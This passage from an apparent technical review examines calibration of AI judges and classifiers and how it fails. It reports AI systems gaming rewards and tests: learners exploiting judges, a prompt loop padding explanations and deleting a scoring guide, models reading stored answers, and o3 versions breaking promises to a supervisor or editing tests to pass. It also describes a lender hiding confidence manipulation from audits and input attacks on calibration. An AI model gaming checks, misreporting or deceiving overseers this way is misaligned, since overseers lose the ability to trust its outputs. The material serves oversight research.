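Here α is the target miss rate, α_t is the working rate that sets the threshold for case t, and err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and their step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which enlarges the next set. A hit raises the rate by 0.05 points, so nine hits offset one miss.

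Over a long enough run, the miss rate approaches 10%, even if someone chooses the cases to cause errors. But with these settings, the proof guarantees only that the miss rate is within 18 points of the target after 1,000 cases, and within 1.8 points after 10,000. The guarantee also covers only the average over time. If misleading peers affect a small share of questions, the method can miss most of those and still meet the target by using larger sets on other questions.

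A coverage guarantee can be of little use to an overseer. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports a test on ten-option questions in which the mix of subjects shifted towards philosophy. A fixed threshold missed the right answer 48.6% of the time, whereas an adaptive one missed it 10.7% of the time, close to its 10% target. But the adaptive sets contained 8.89 of the ten options on average. Random sets of that size would have covered the right answer 88.9% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the adaptive method, so the adaptive sets gave the overseer almost no information about which answer was right.

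The method also relies on correct reports of whether each set contained the right answer. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) shows that wrong reports break the guarantee. Suppose each report is wrong with probability p, independently of everything else. If the true miss rate is e, the reported miss rate is e(1 − p) + (1 − e)p, and the updates hold this reported rate at 10%. With 5% of reports wrong, the true miss rate settles at 5.6%. With 10% wrong, it must fall to zero, which generally means returning nearly every option.

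One of their repairs ignores reports that cannot be true, such as a miss when the set contained every option. Random errors in the reports make the sets too large, which is safer than making them too small. The problem is worse if an overseer takes the outcomes from other models that have accepted the same wrong answer. Those models would report misses as hits, and the updates would shrink the sets when coverage was already too low.

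## A recalibrated judge used as the reward in training

In the tests so far, nobody trained a model to raise a score produced by a fitted correction, but developers do this when they use a recalibrated judge as a reward. The model in training (the learner) writes answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the judge overrates some kind of wrong answer, training tends to produce more of that kind. Researchers call it overoptimization when the score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. If the correction was fitted before training, its own scores help cause a distribution shift away from the answers it was fitted on.

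### A judge fitted once and then frozen

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured whether fitted calibration holds when the judge is used as the reward in training. Their judge has 26.1 billion parameters and is built on an open Qwen model, with extra training in choosing among listed options. It reads a mathematics problem and an answer, without the reference solution, and returns a probability that the final answer is correct. The researchers ask it twice, swapping the order of the options "correct" and "incorrect", and average the results.

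They then applied a Platt fit (a = 1.036, b = −0.556) based on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. The fit lowers 90% to 85% and 50% to 36%. With the judge and the fit frozen, they trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps. At each step, it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. Training raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for their problem and lowered that of the rest.

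Training produced 25,600 answers, which the researchers checked against reference solutions. The fitted probabilities had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.074, a Brier score of 0.077 and an AUROC of 0.956. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. The learner's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when the reference solutions determined the reward. With random rewards, it reached 72.8%.

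Agnihotri and Kapoor repeated the training with a comparison judge that used the same base model's ordinary output probabilities. Its calibration error was 0.141, and its average reward was 0.09 to 0.13 below the true accuracy. This judge also had a Platt fit from the same 1,024 answers, so fitting can't explain why the other judge did better, but that judge's extra training probably does.

No run used the main judge without its fit, so the experiment doesn't show that the fit helped the learner, and there are two reasons to doubt that it helped much. Training compares each score with the average for the same problem, so an error that raises all eight scores equally has no effect. The learner trained with the better calibrated judge also finished only 1.3 percentage points ahead of the other learner, with an interval from −0.5 to 3.1.

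An average reward below the true accuracy is also weaker evidence against overoptimization than it seems. Suppose 80% of answers are right, and the judge gives right answers 85% on average and wrong ones 30%. The average reward is then 0.74. If the learner found wrong answers that scored 50%, the average would rise to 0.78, still below the accuracy of 0.80. A gap between reward and accuracy that stays steady over 100 steps is better evidence than a reward that is below accuracy.

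### Too much confidence on hard problems

In a separate run of 50 steps, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the learner only on 1,758 problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. The judge gave the answers an average 28% probability of being right, but only 17% were. The calibration error was 0.11 and the AUROC was 0.89.

The lower success rate seems a better explanation than overoptimization, because the share of wrong answers that the judge marked correct stayed at 9–10% throughout. In the set used for fitting, 36% of the answers were right. If that rate falls to 17% and nothing else changes, an answer with a fitted confidence of 50% has only a 27% chance of being right. On the full set of problems, where the learner was right more than half the time, the fitted confidences were too low. An intercept fitted at a 36% success rate would produce both errors, just as Platt scaling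 carried the old task's success rate over to a new task.

Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting on about a hundred labelled hard answers. That should correct the average, but it would not help the judge recognize right answers. The judge already missed 35% of right answers at a threshold of 50%, and a lower intercept would push more of them below it.

These results come from one run per reward, on mathematics only, with a judge about 15 times the size of the learner. Both researchers work at FuturixAI, which built the judge, but the judge is public, so others can repeat the test. The comparison with the reference solutions makes the main result credible for this pair of models, because a learner that had merely fooled the judge would not have done as well in that comparison. The result may not hold over thousands of steps, or with a learner as capable as its judge.

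### The ranking survives the fit

Suppose the judge gives a fluent wrong answer 95% and a right answer to the same problem 80%. Agnihotri and Kapoor's fit changes these to 92% and 71%. Like any strictly increasing correction, the fit leaves the wrong answer with the higher reward. In this case it also widens the lead from 15 points to about 21, so training favours the wrong answer more strongly.

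Developers often limit the damage by penalizing the learner for moving away from its original behaviour. With original probabilities π(x), a reward r(x) and a training strength β, the ideal outcome of such training is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \pi(x)\, e^{\beta r(x)}$$

At a strength of 4, a lead of 0.15 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by 1.8, and a lead of 0.22 multiplies them by 2.4. A correction that shrinks the lead slows the movement towards the wrong answer, as weaker training would, but can't reverse it.

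### The same kind of fit with weaker judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, also recalibrated a frozen judge with a two-parameter fit and used the result as a reward, with much worse outcomes. Wang trained learners with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics for 150 to 250 steps, using eight judges from four model families and no penalty for moving away from the original behaviour. The labels for the fit came from the learners' own answers before training, so they should have suited the learners better than Agnihotri and Kapoor's labels, which came from other models.

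| | Agnihotri and Kapoor, all problems | Agnihotri and Kapoor, hard problems | Wang, 7B Qwen judge | Wang, 1B OLMo judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's parameters | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Judge's AUROC | 0.956 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Held-out accuracy | 72% → 77% | 72% → 74% | 61% → 61% | 33% → 2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | – | 9–10% throughout | 22% → 54% | 43% → 99% |

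For Agnihotri and Kapoor's runs, the AUROC comes from answers written during training, and for Wang's it comes from answers written before training. The two studies also used different thresholds for accepting an answer, so changes within a column are more informative than differences between columns.

Wang tested 12 combinations of judge and learner, and average held-out accuracy rose by no more than four percentage points in any of them. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. As a control, Wang trained both learners with rewards based on the reference answers. This raised the larger learner's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges had prevented an improvement it could have made. The smaller learner's accuracy showed no clear gain even with correct rewards, so the judges explain its fall to 2% but not its failure to improve.

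The wrong answers that fooled the judges were ordinary solutions with a small mistake. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The learner worked out each number correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave this answer a fitted confidence of 82%.

Judges that ranked answers better before training were exploited less deeply by the end. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between a judge's initial AUROC and the final depth of exploitation was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The combinations share judges and learners, so the true uncertainty is larger. Still, ranking ability seems to be what protects a judge, and a two-number fit does not change it.

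Agnihotri and Kapoor's run on hard problems may have stopped just as exploitation was about to begin. They saw none in 50 steps, but their judge's AUROC on those problems was close to that of Wang's best judge, which typically took 45 to 49 steps to start accepting 30% of the wrong answers it would at first have rejected. The steps aren't equivalent, because Agnihotri and Kapoor used four times as many answers per step as Wang, a lower learning rate and a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

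An overseer who labelled answers during training could have caught most of the failures in Wang's experiments early. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 57% of the smaller learner's held-out answers to accepting 91%, while the learner's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Labelling a hundred new answers every few dozen steps would expose a gap of that size, but labels collected only before training would not.

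### Why labels on ordinary answers miss the danger

Suppose the judge gives a 95% probability of being correct to a kind of answer that is always wrong, and the learner writes this kind once in a hundred answers. The mistake adds less than 0.01 to the calibration error, so the judge can still pass an ordinary calibration test. Training on the judge's scores can then make these answers common, so that most of the answers the judge rates at 95% are wrong.

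Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, tested this with a model that answered trivia questions after a user had voiced a wrong belief. Optimizing for the score of a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The researchers then replaced the judge's score with the true score on labelled answers. After they had labelled 256 of the model's ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were already right.

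Their remedy, envelope sampling, chooses answers to label from those the model would be likely to give after optimization against the uncorrected judge, with extra weight on the less likely ones. About half of the labels then went to wrong answers, and 256 labels reduced the error rate to 2.1%. The researchers allowed only two answers to each question, so they could calculate the optimized models exactly from a formula instead of training them.

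They also trained a model to write notes on conversations between doctors and patients. The judge gave higher scores to complete notes, including those with vital signs such as blood pressure, so it overrated notes that invented vital signs. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When the eight were ordinary notes, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% before training to 19.8% after it. When the eight came from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0%. The labels came from GPT-5.6 Terra, not from physicians.

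Better labels worked here because both corrections could change the judge's ranking. A new instruction to penalize invented findings can make the judge rank a bad note below a good one. A Platt fit to the same labels could only have lowered the scores of all the notes the judge had rated equally highly by the same amount, including the honest ones.

### A loop that copied its judge's wording

A system can also exploit a judge without training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes self-improving loops that reviewed contracts and code at a company. One language model rewrote another's instructions, a judge scored the resulting work, and the loop kept changes that raised the score, all without changing the models' parameters.

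One of the judge's tasks was to decide whether an explanation of a contract defect matched a human reviewer's. The judge favoured certain standard terms. The loop produced new instructions for the reviewing model to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewing model's precision at finding defects did not change.

Wahi's judge gave verdicts and ratings without a fitted probability, so this isn't a direct test of fitted calibration. It does show how little effort an exploit can take. A calibration fitted before the change would have treated the new explanations like the old ones.

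A correction to the judge itself also failed to carry over to other code. Developers tuned the judge's instructions on 15 folders of code until its ratings matched the reference ratings in 80% of cases. Across all 54 folders, they matched in 51.9% of cases, which implies about 41% on the 39 folders outside the tuning set. A model had produced the reference ratings for those 39, so some of the disagreement may come from that model's errors.

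In another loop, a rewritten prompt deleted the judge's whole scoring guide. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies, so it recorded a default rating of 3 out of 5 every time. This constant rating was closer on average to the reference ratings than the judge's noisy ratings had been, with an average distance of 0.92 instead of 0.96, so the loop adopted the empty guide. Similarly, always reporting the base rate can pass a calibration test.

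The loops now include one case that no honest review could pass, so a perfect score signals cheating. The idea came by accident from a contract test in which models with access to files read stored answers and passed all 47 cases, including one whose reference answer made no sense. Without file access, the pass rate was 68.1%. Most of Wahi's figures come from single runs on small test sets, with one family of models, on systems that outsiders can't inspect.

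### Refitting after sycophancy training

An overseer may have to correct a model after a flawed reward has changed it. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, or to tell users what they want to hear. The reward was 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, with a bonus for confident wording. Sahoo then measured the model's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions.

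The calibration error was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model. A difference this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.38), so the "collapse" in the title did not occur in this experiment. The training may have been too weak, since the original model tended to correct planted errors. The exam questions also included no user with a wrong belief for the model to agree with. A sycophantic model could be well calibrated on such questions and still be badly overconfident when a user suggests an answer.

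Sahoo then fitted a matrix-scaling correction on 200 labelled questions and tested it on the other 800. It removed 40% of the calibration error for the original model, 61% for the sycophantic one and 64% for a third model trained on correct answers. With four options, the correction has only 20 numbers to fit, far fewer than the ten thousand that made matrix scaling fail on Guo and colleagues' picture classifier. It can also change how the options rank, and it raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3 percentage points.

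Sahoo argues that training on the flawed reward had a lasting effect, because the sycophantic model's error after refitting was 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the model trained on correct answers. That difference is small, and the original model, which had no sycophancy training, ended with the highest error of the three, 0.060. The firmer conclusion is that fresh labels can repair confidence on ordinary questions once training has stopped. Sahoo did not test whether the repaired confidence would stay calibrated if it were used as the reward in further training.

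### Stumbling on errors and aiming at the grader

Wang's learners could exploit their judges without detecting that a judge existed. When a wrong answer happened to score well, training made similar answers more likely, and they became common. A model that can detect that it is being graded could instead infer what its grader rewards and optimize its answers for that.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking if it forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match. The grader may be a reward model in training, a test, or a monitor in deployment. Such a model may behave well for as long as it believes that good behaviour is rewarded. By contrast, a model that always skips difficult software tests may have learned a narrow habit that was rewarded, without reasoning about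 rewards.

When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike. To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI train two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the users or developers prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If both copies follow the grader, they write different code, and the size of the difference measures reward-seeking.

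*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. It also reports a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then could complete its task only by using it.

| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
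|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described the company's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late version followed the grader much more closely than the early one, and the same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify a report.

Training that rewards a narrow form of cheating also seems to increase reward-seeking more broadly, though the size of the effect varies between models. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. The difference between its two copies averaged 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Similar training raised the difference for Kimi K2.5 only from 2 to 15 points.

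The rise over o3's training was seen in one run, mostly on short coding tasks. The method needed considerable adjustment to work reliably, and the invented documents may have changed more in the models than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not measure calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not test whether their learner represented its judge at all, so their result is evidence only about a learner that might find the judge's errors by chance rather than by searching for them.

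Reward-seeking would undermine fitted calibration in a different way, by making the labelled sample unrepresentative. Suppose an overseer checks whether a model keeps its promises while the model believes that its grader rewards honesty. At the late version's rates, the model keeps 91% of its promises, so a fitted confidence of 91% looks calibrated. If the model comes to believe that its grader rewards only finished tasks, it keeps 13%, and the same confidence is 78 points too high. Collecting more labels under the first belief would only make the overseer more confident in the 91% figure.

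## A classifier whose confidence was lowered for chosen cases

Many institutions let a model decide only when it is confident and send the other cases to a slower process. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows how an institution could abuse this practice. A lender that wants to avoid some group of applicants could make its model report false uncertainty about them, then demand extra reviews and paperwork until they give up. Regulators would see few outright refusals and an accurate model.

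The researchers built such models on five datasets. They trained each model normally and calibrated it with temperature scaling. They then trained it further to be less confident about one chosen group while giving the same answers.

| Prediction | Group with lowered confidence | Share of cases | Overall accuracy | ECE | Error in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of artificial data points | Points in one rectangle | 5.3% | 97.6% → 97.6% | 0.033 → 0.091 | 0.372 |
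| Category of a picture | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0% → 83.9% | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.585 |
| Age from a face | White men | 22.9% | 56.9% → 57.0% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7% → 91.8% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Income above $50,000 | Married, in a professional job | 8.4% | 85.0% → 84.9% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.092 |

The extra training moved the classifier's confidence for the group into a range called the targeted bin. Accuracy within each group changed by less than 0.2 percentage points, so an audit of accuracy would miss the manipulation. A calibration check detects it because the classifier's confidence for the targeted group is now far below its accuracy.

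The overall ECE is a poor way to detect this manipulation. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an auditor might tolerate an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03, since no model is perfectly calibrated. With a limit of 0.03, the manipulated loan and income models would pass, while the picture and face models would fail even before anyone manipulated them. The manipulation is much easier to see in the errors in the targeted bins.

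The ECE figures may also make detection look easier than it is. Changing the confidence on 1% of the pictures can't raise the ECE by more than 0.02, but it rose by 0.116. Most of that rise must come from pictures other than the willows, because the extra training disturbed the network's confidence on those too. A more careful provider could avoid this, because the researchers prove that it is always possible to alter a network's confidence inside a chosen region and nowhere else.

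A provider could also lower the group's confidence by less. In the mildest version of the loan test, the error in the targeted bin was only 0.042, but the group's confidences overlapped so heavily with everyone else's that a threshold could no longer separate the two.

### Proving calibration without revealing the model

A lender will usually refuse to hand its model to an auditor. The proposed audit gets around this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It has four steps:

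1. The provider commits to its model, which fixes every parameter without disclosing any of them.
2. For each case in a reference dataset, the provider proves that the confidence comes from the committed model.
3. It proves that it sorted the cases into bins correctly and added up the confidences and right answers in each bin.
4. It reveals a single result, which is whether the error in every bin is within an agreed tolerance.

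For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case on a laptop, or about an hour for the 9,000 reference loans. For the face model, the researchers estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per picture. At that rate, the 4,741 reference pictures would take 18 days and require six terabytes of communication.

Models are often miscalibrated by accident, so a failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate. Passing is evidence only about the kinds of cases in the reference data. As they removed more of the chosen group from that data, the manipulation became harder to detect. When they removed the whole group, the audit showed only slight underconfidence, probably because the extra training had also affected similar cases.

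It therefore matters who supplies the reference data. If the auditor supplies it, the provider can't pick easy cases, but collecting it is expensive. The provider can supply it more cheaply, but then the auditor has to trust that it is representative. The auditor also needs assurance that the committed model is the one that decides real applications.

### How 5% of cases disappear in an average

For example, a lender's model might predict that each of 1,000 applicants will repay. The lender approves applicants if the model's confidence is at least 80% and sends the others to a long review. It has lowered the model's confidence from 90% to 60% for 50 applicants it doesn't want.

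| Applicants | Number | Share who would repay | Reported confidence | Confidence after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Doubtful | 150 | 60% | 60% | 67.5% |
| Unwanted | 50 | 90% | 60% | 67.5% |

The confidence for the unwanted applicants is 30 points too low, but they are only 5% of all applicants, so the ECE is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. Checking each bin can miss this error too, because the unwanted applicants share a bin with the doubtful ones. Of the 200 people given 60% confidence, 135 would repay, or 67.5%. The bin's error is therefore 7.5 points, which an auditor with a tolerance of 10 points would accept.

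The lender can remove even this trace by leaving the 50 out of the reference data, since the other 950 are perfectly calibrated. Or it can fit a correction on all 1,000, which raises the 60% confidence to 67.5%. Every bin's error is then zero, but the unwanted applicants are still below the 80% threshold. A zero-knowledge proof would correctly certify this model as well calibrated. Reporters can also withhold information in other ways while staying perfectly calibrated.

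### Different chances behind the same confidence

The lender's refitted model has no calibration error, but it has a grouping loss. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe this as the loss from giving the same confidence to cases with different true probabilities. In their example, a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer, but some of them are certain to have it and the others have a 20% risk.

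If p is the reported confidence, c the average success rate among cases with that confidence, and q a case's true probability, the expected Brier score has three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-q)^2]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{chance}}$$

With equal numbers of both kinds of patient, the calibration part is 0, the grouping part is 0.4² = 0.16 and the chance part is 0.08. Two thirds of the 0.24 score therefore comes from treating different patients alike. For the lender, refitting removes the calibration part of 0.001 and leaves a grouping loss of 0.003. That loss is also an average, so it too is small when the group is small.

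Nobody can observe a single case's true probability, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower limit for the grouping loss. They split cases with similar confidence into regions according to their features, then compare the regions' success rates. On drawings, toys and other unusual versions of ImageNet's categories, ConvNeXt was well calibrated overall after isotonic regression, but it was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. On ordinary ImageNet photographs they found little or no grouping loss. Distribution shift alone can therefore cause grouping loss, so finding it doesn't show that anyone deliberately manipulated the classifier. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same kind of estimate to language models' confidence in their answers.

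Grouping loss also limits what an overseer can do with a recalibrated confidence. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025), Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues prove that the best possible rule for making a yes/no decision from this confidence alone is to apply the right threshold to it. Even this rule can't approve the lender's 50 unwanted applicants without also approving the 150 doubtful ones.

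### Checking calibration group by group

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated both overall and within every group that an efficient procedure can pick out from the data. The lender's model fails this requirement for unwanted applicants. Among those with a refitted confidence of 67.5%, 90% would repay, a gap of 22.5 percentage points.

*KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, repairs such gaps by fitting a separate Platt map for each group. Separate maps would return the unwanted applicants to 90% and the doubtful ones to 60%. Unlike a single map, they can change how people in different groups rank relative to each other. But someone has to name the groups first. The group in Rabanser and colleagues' loan test was defined by age, credit score and loan purpose together, so checking each feature separately would have mixed its members with other applicants.

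Group checks also take many labels. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, use a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, for the sampling error in each confidence bin. To measure a success rate to within a margin m, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, it requires

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m^2}$$

With δ at 5%, the bound gives these numbers for one group at one level of confidence:

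| Margin | Labels needed | Random cases to draw if 5% qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 points | 37 | 740 |
| 10 points | 185 | 3,700 |
| 5 points | 738 | 14,760 |

The bound is cautious, and an auditor who samples more heavily from a suspect group can avoid most of the extra draws. Searching for an unknown group is much harder. Ten features with four values each give 7,680 groups defined by the values of three features. Checking every group at ten levels of confidence, with at most a 5% chance that any estimate is off by more than 10 points, takes 747 labels per group at each level. If cases were spread evenly, the auditor would have to draw about 480,000. An auditor with a few thousand labels has to choose which groups to check.

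### Inputs altered to distort confidence

Outsiders can also distort a model's confidence by altering its inputs. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) changed pictures slightly to shift a classifier's confidence without changing its answer. Their most damaging attack lowered confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones. It increased the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 0.052 to 0.606 on pictures in 100 categories, while accuracy stayed at 88%. Confidence was easier to lower than to raise. Lowering a confidence of 90% by ten points typically took 6 queries to the model, while raising it to 99% took 31.

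Recalibration gave no protection. With temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.034 on clean pictures and 0.643 on attacked ones. Obadinma and colleagues designed the best defence for this network specifically for these attacks. It raises low confidences, and it kept the ECE to 0.218. It works because the classifier is usually right, but it also hides genuine uncertainty. Averaging two networks helped when a confidence-lowering attack targeted only one of them. The average's ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.091, while the targeted network's own ECE reached 0.572.

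Later studies extended these attacks to other kinds of model. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that classify items by their links to other items, as a bank might classify accounts by their transactions. They changed a few links and tested nine calibration methods. One method had the lowest error under their full attack on all eight datasets. It changes how much weight the network gives each link instead of rescaling the network's confidence.

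With language models, the answers often change along with the confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, reduced average stated confidence by up to 30% by altering prompts, and most defences failed or made things worse. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested models similar to Jev on clean pages and on pages with planted content. Their calibration error was low on the clean pages but ranged from 7% to 53% on the others. In one case, accuracy was 37% and average confidence was 76%.

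Fillioux and colleagues try to set an upper limit in advance on the calibration error of medical image classifiers. For each confidence bin, they add the measured calibration error, the sampling margin and an estimate of how far small changes to an image could move the confidence. The limit held in at least 90% of bins when the test images resembled the fitting data. Under distribution shift, it held in as few as 23% of bins for one network. The limits were also loose, often 0.3 or more away from the measured error, so an overseer would rarely find them reassuring.

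### What an auditor has to see

Whoever fits a calibration map can also choose data that makes the map look good. An auditor who receives only the final confidences and a calibration figure can't tell whether this has happened. To check, the auditor needs the raw scores, the map and their own data.

An overseer who has the raw scores and the map can detect manipulation that happens after the model produces its score. A lender could leave its model unaltered and use a separate map to lower the confidence for one group from 90% to 60%, which is the reverse of KAISEN's repair. The raw scores would still be 90%, so the overseer could see the change. A zero-knowledge proof could cover this step if the provider committed to the map together with the model.

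If the lender has altered the model itself, the raw scores are already 60%, and only repayment outcomes for the group can show that they are too low. Those outcomes may not exist, because people who give up during the review never receive a loan. The lender's records then contain repayment data mainly for the applicants it wanted. An auditor would have to find similar borrowers at other lenders, or require the lender to approve a random sample of the applicants to whom its model assigns low confidence.

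## Forecasters who pass a calibration test without being informative

After refitting, the lender's model had no calibration error, but it still grouped 50 good applicants with 150 doubtful ones. A forecaster can even pass a calibration test while knowing nothing. Statisticians and economists have studied this problem for decades, usually using rain forecasts as the example.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) described calibration as a test for daily forecasts. Dawid proved that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, and learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, will pass in the long run. The same is true of any subset of days chosen without looking ahead, such as the days after rain. He also noted that a forecaster can pass by always giving the base rate.

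A simple case, in which dry and wet days alternate, appears both in Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, and in later work by Foster and Hart (2023):

| Forecaster | On dry days | On wet days | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly right | 10% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

The nearly right forecaster is the only one with any calibration error, yet is far more useful than the one who always says 50%.

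### Passing without any knowledge

A forecaster who always reports the base rate has to know it, and may fail the calibration test if the weather changes. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster with no prior knowledge of the weather can pass whatever the weather does, by drawing forecasts at random in the right way.

The randomness is essential because an opponent who controls the weather and can predict each forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Drawing each forecast at random prevents this, because the opponent must choose the weather before seeing the day's draw. The opponent may still know the odds of each draw and the whole history.

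Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof:

1. Treat forecasting as a game that lasts a fixed number of days. The forecaster picks from a short list, such as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. A "rainmaker" picks the weather, perhaps at random, and tries to spoil the forecaster's calibration.
2. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy. The forecaster could then work out the true chance of rain each day and announce the nearest number on the list. Over many days, the frequencies would come close to the forecasts.
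3. So every strategy of the rainmaker has a good reply. Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers finite games in which players may randomize. It implies that one randomized strategy does as well against every rainmaker, including one the forecaster knows nothing about.

The last step is surprising because having a solution for each case does not generally mean that one solution works for all of them. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but no woman is the mother of all children. Several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear.

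Passing means the calibration error becomes small over many forecasts. Hart shows that with N numbers on the list, N³ days are enough to bring the expected error down to 1/N. With 10 numbers, 1,000 days are enough for an expected error of 10 percentage points, and with 100 numbers, a million days are enough for an error of one point. A million daily forecasts would take about 2,700 years, but a widely used AI system can answer a million questions quickly.

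Hart's proof shows only that a strategy exists. He calls the procedure in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) the simplest explicit one. It uses only the forecaster's own record. Suppose there have been three more rainy days than predicted among the days forecast at 45%, and six fewer than predicted among those forecast at 55%. The forecaster now says 45% with probability two thirds and 55% with probability one third. Rain would worsen the record at 45% and improve the one at 55%, while a dry day would do the opposite. With these odds, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel either way, so the rainmaker can do little damage to the forecaster's calibration.

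### Stricter tests of the same kind

A tester could catch the person who always says 50% by looking only at days after rain, since in the alternating example it never rains on those days. But adding more checks of this kind doesn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra describe a proof by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that an ignorant forecaster can pass an endless list of such checks at once, including every check that a computer program could carry out. The proof guarantees that the forecasts will eventually match what has already happened on each subset of days checked, but they may still be no good for the next day.

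Sandroni then proved in 2003 that other tests share this weakness. His theorem covers any test that uses only the forecasts and the outcomes, ends after a fixed number of forecasts, and has a high probability, say 95%, of passing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever those probabilities are. An ignorant forecaster who knows the test can then also pass it with 95% probability, on every possible sequence of outcomes. The proof uses the same kind of game, but here the forecaster wins by passing the test.

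If a test of a single forecast must pass truthful forecasters 95% of the time, it can fail a forecast only after an outcome to which the forecast gave 5% or less. So someone who says 50% can never fail. Longer tests give the tester more evidence, but the forecaster can always hedge more cleverly.

Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of the tests that might be used. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scoring rules are good for comparing forecasters but can't validate one on its own. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best possible for tosses of a fair coin and terrible for sunrises, so a tester who doesn't know how predictable the events are can't tell whether that score is good.

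### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can fail

Each way around Sandroni's theorem drops one of its assumptions. In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) drop the assumption that the test can use only the forecasts actually made. Before any data arrive, their expert must hand over a theory that gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history, including those that never occur.

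For each theory, their test lists in advance the sequences of outcomes that would refute it. These lie in regions around a fixed collection of sequences, and the regions are so small that the theory gives them almost no probability, so the true theory passes. But whatever random method an ignorant expert uses to pick a theory, some sequences will refute nearly every theory the expert might have picked.

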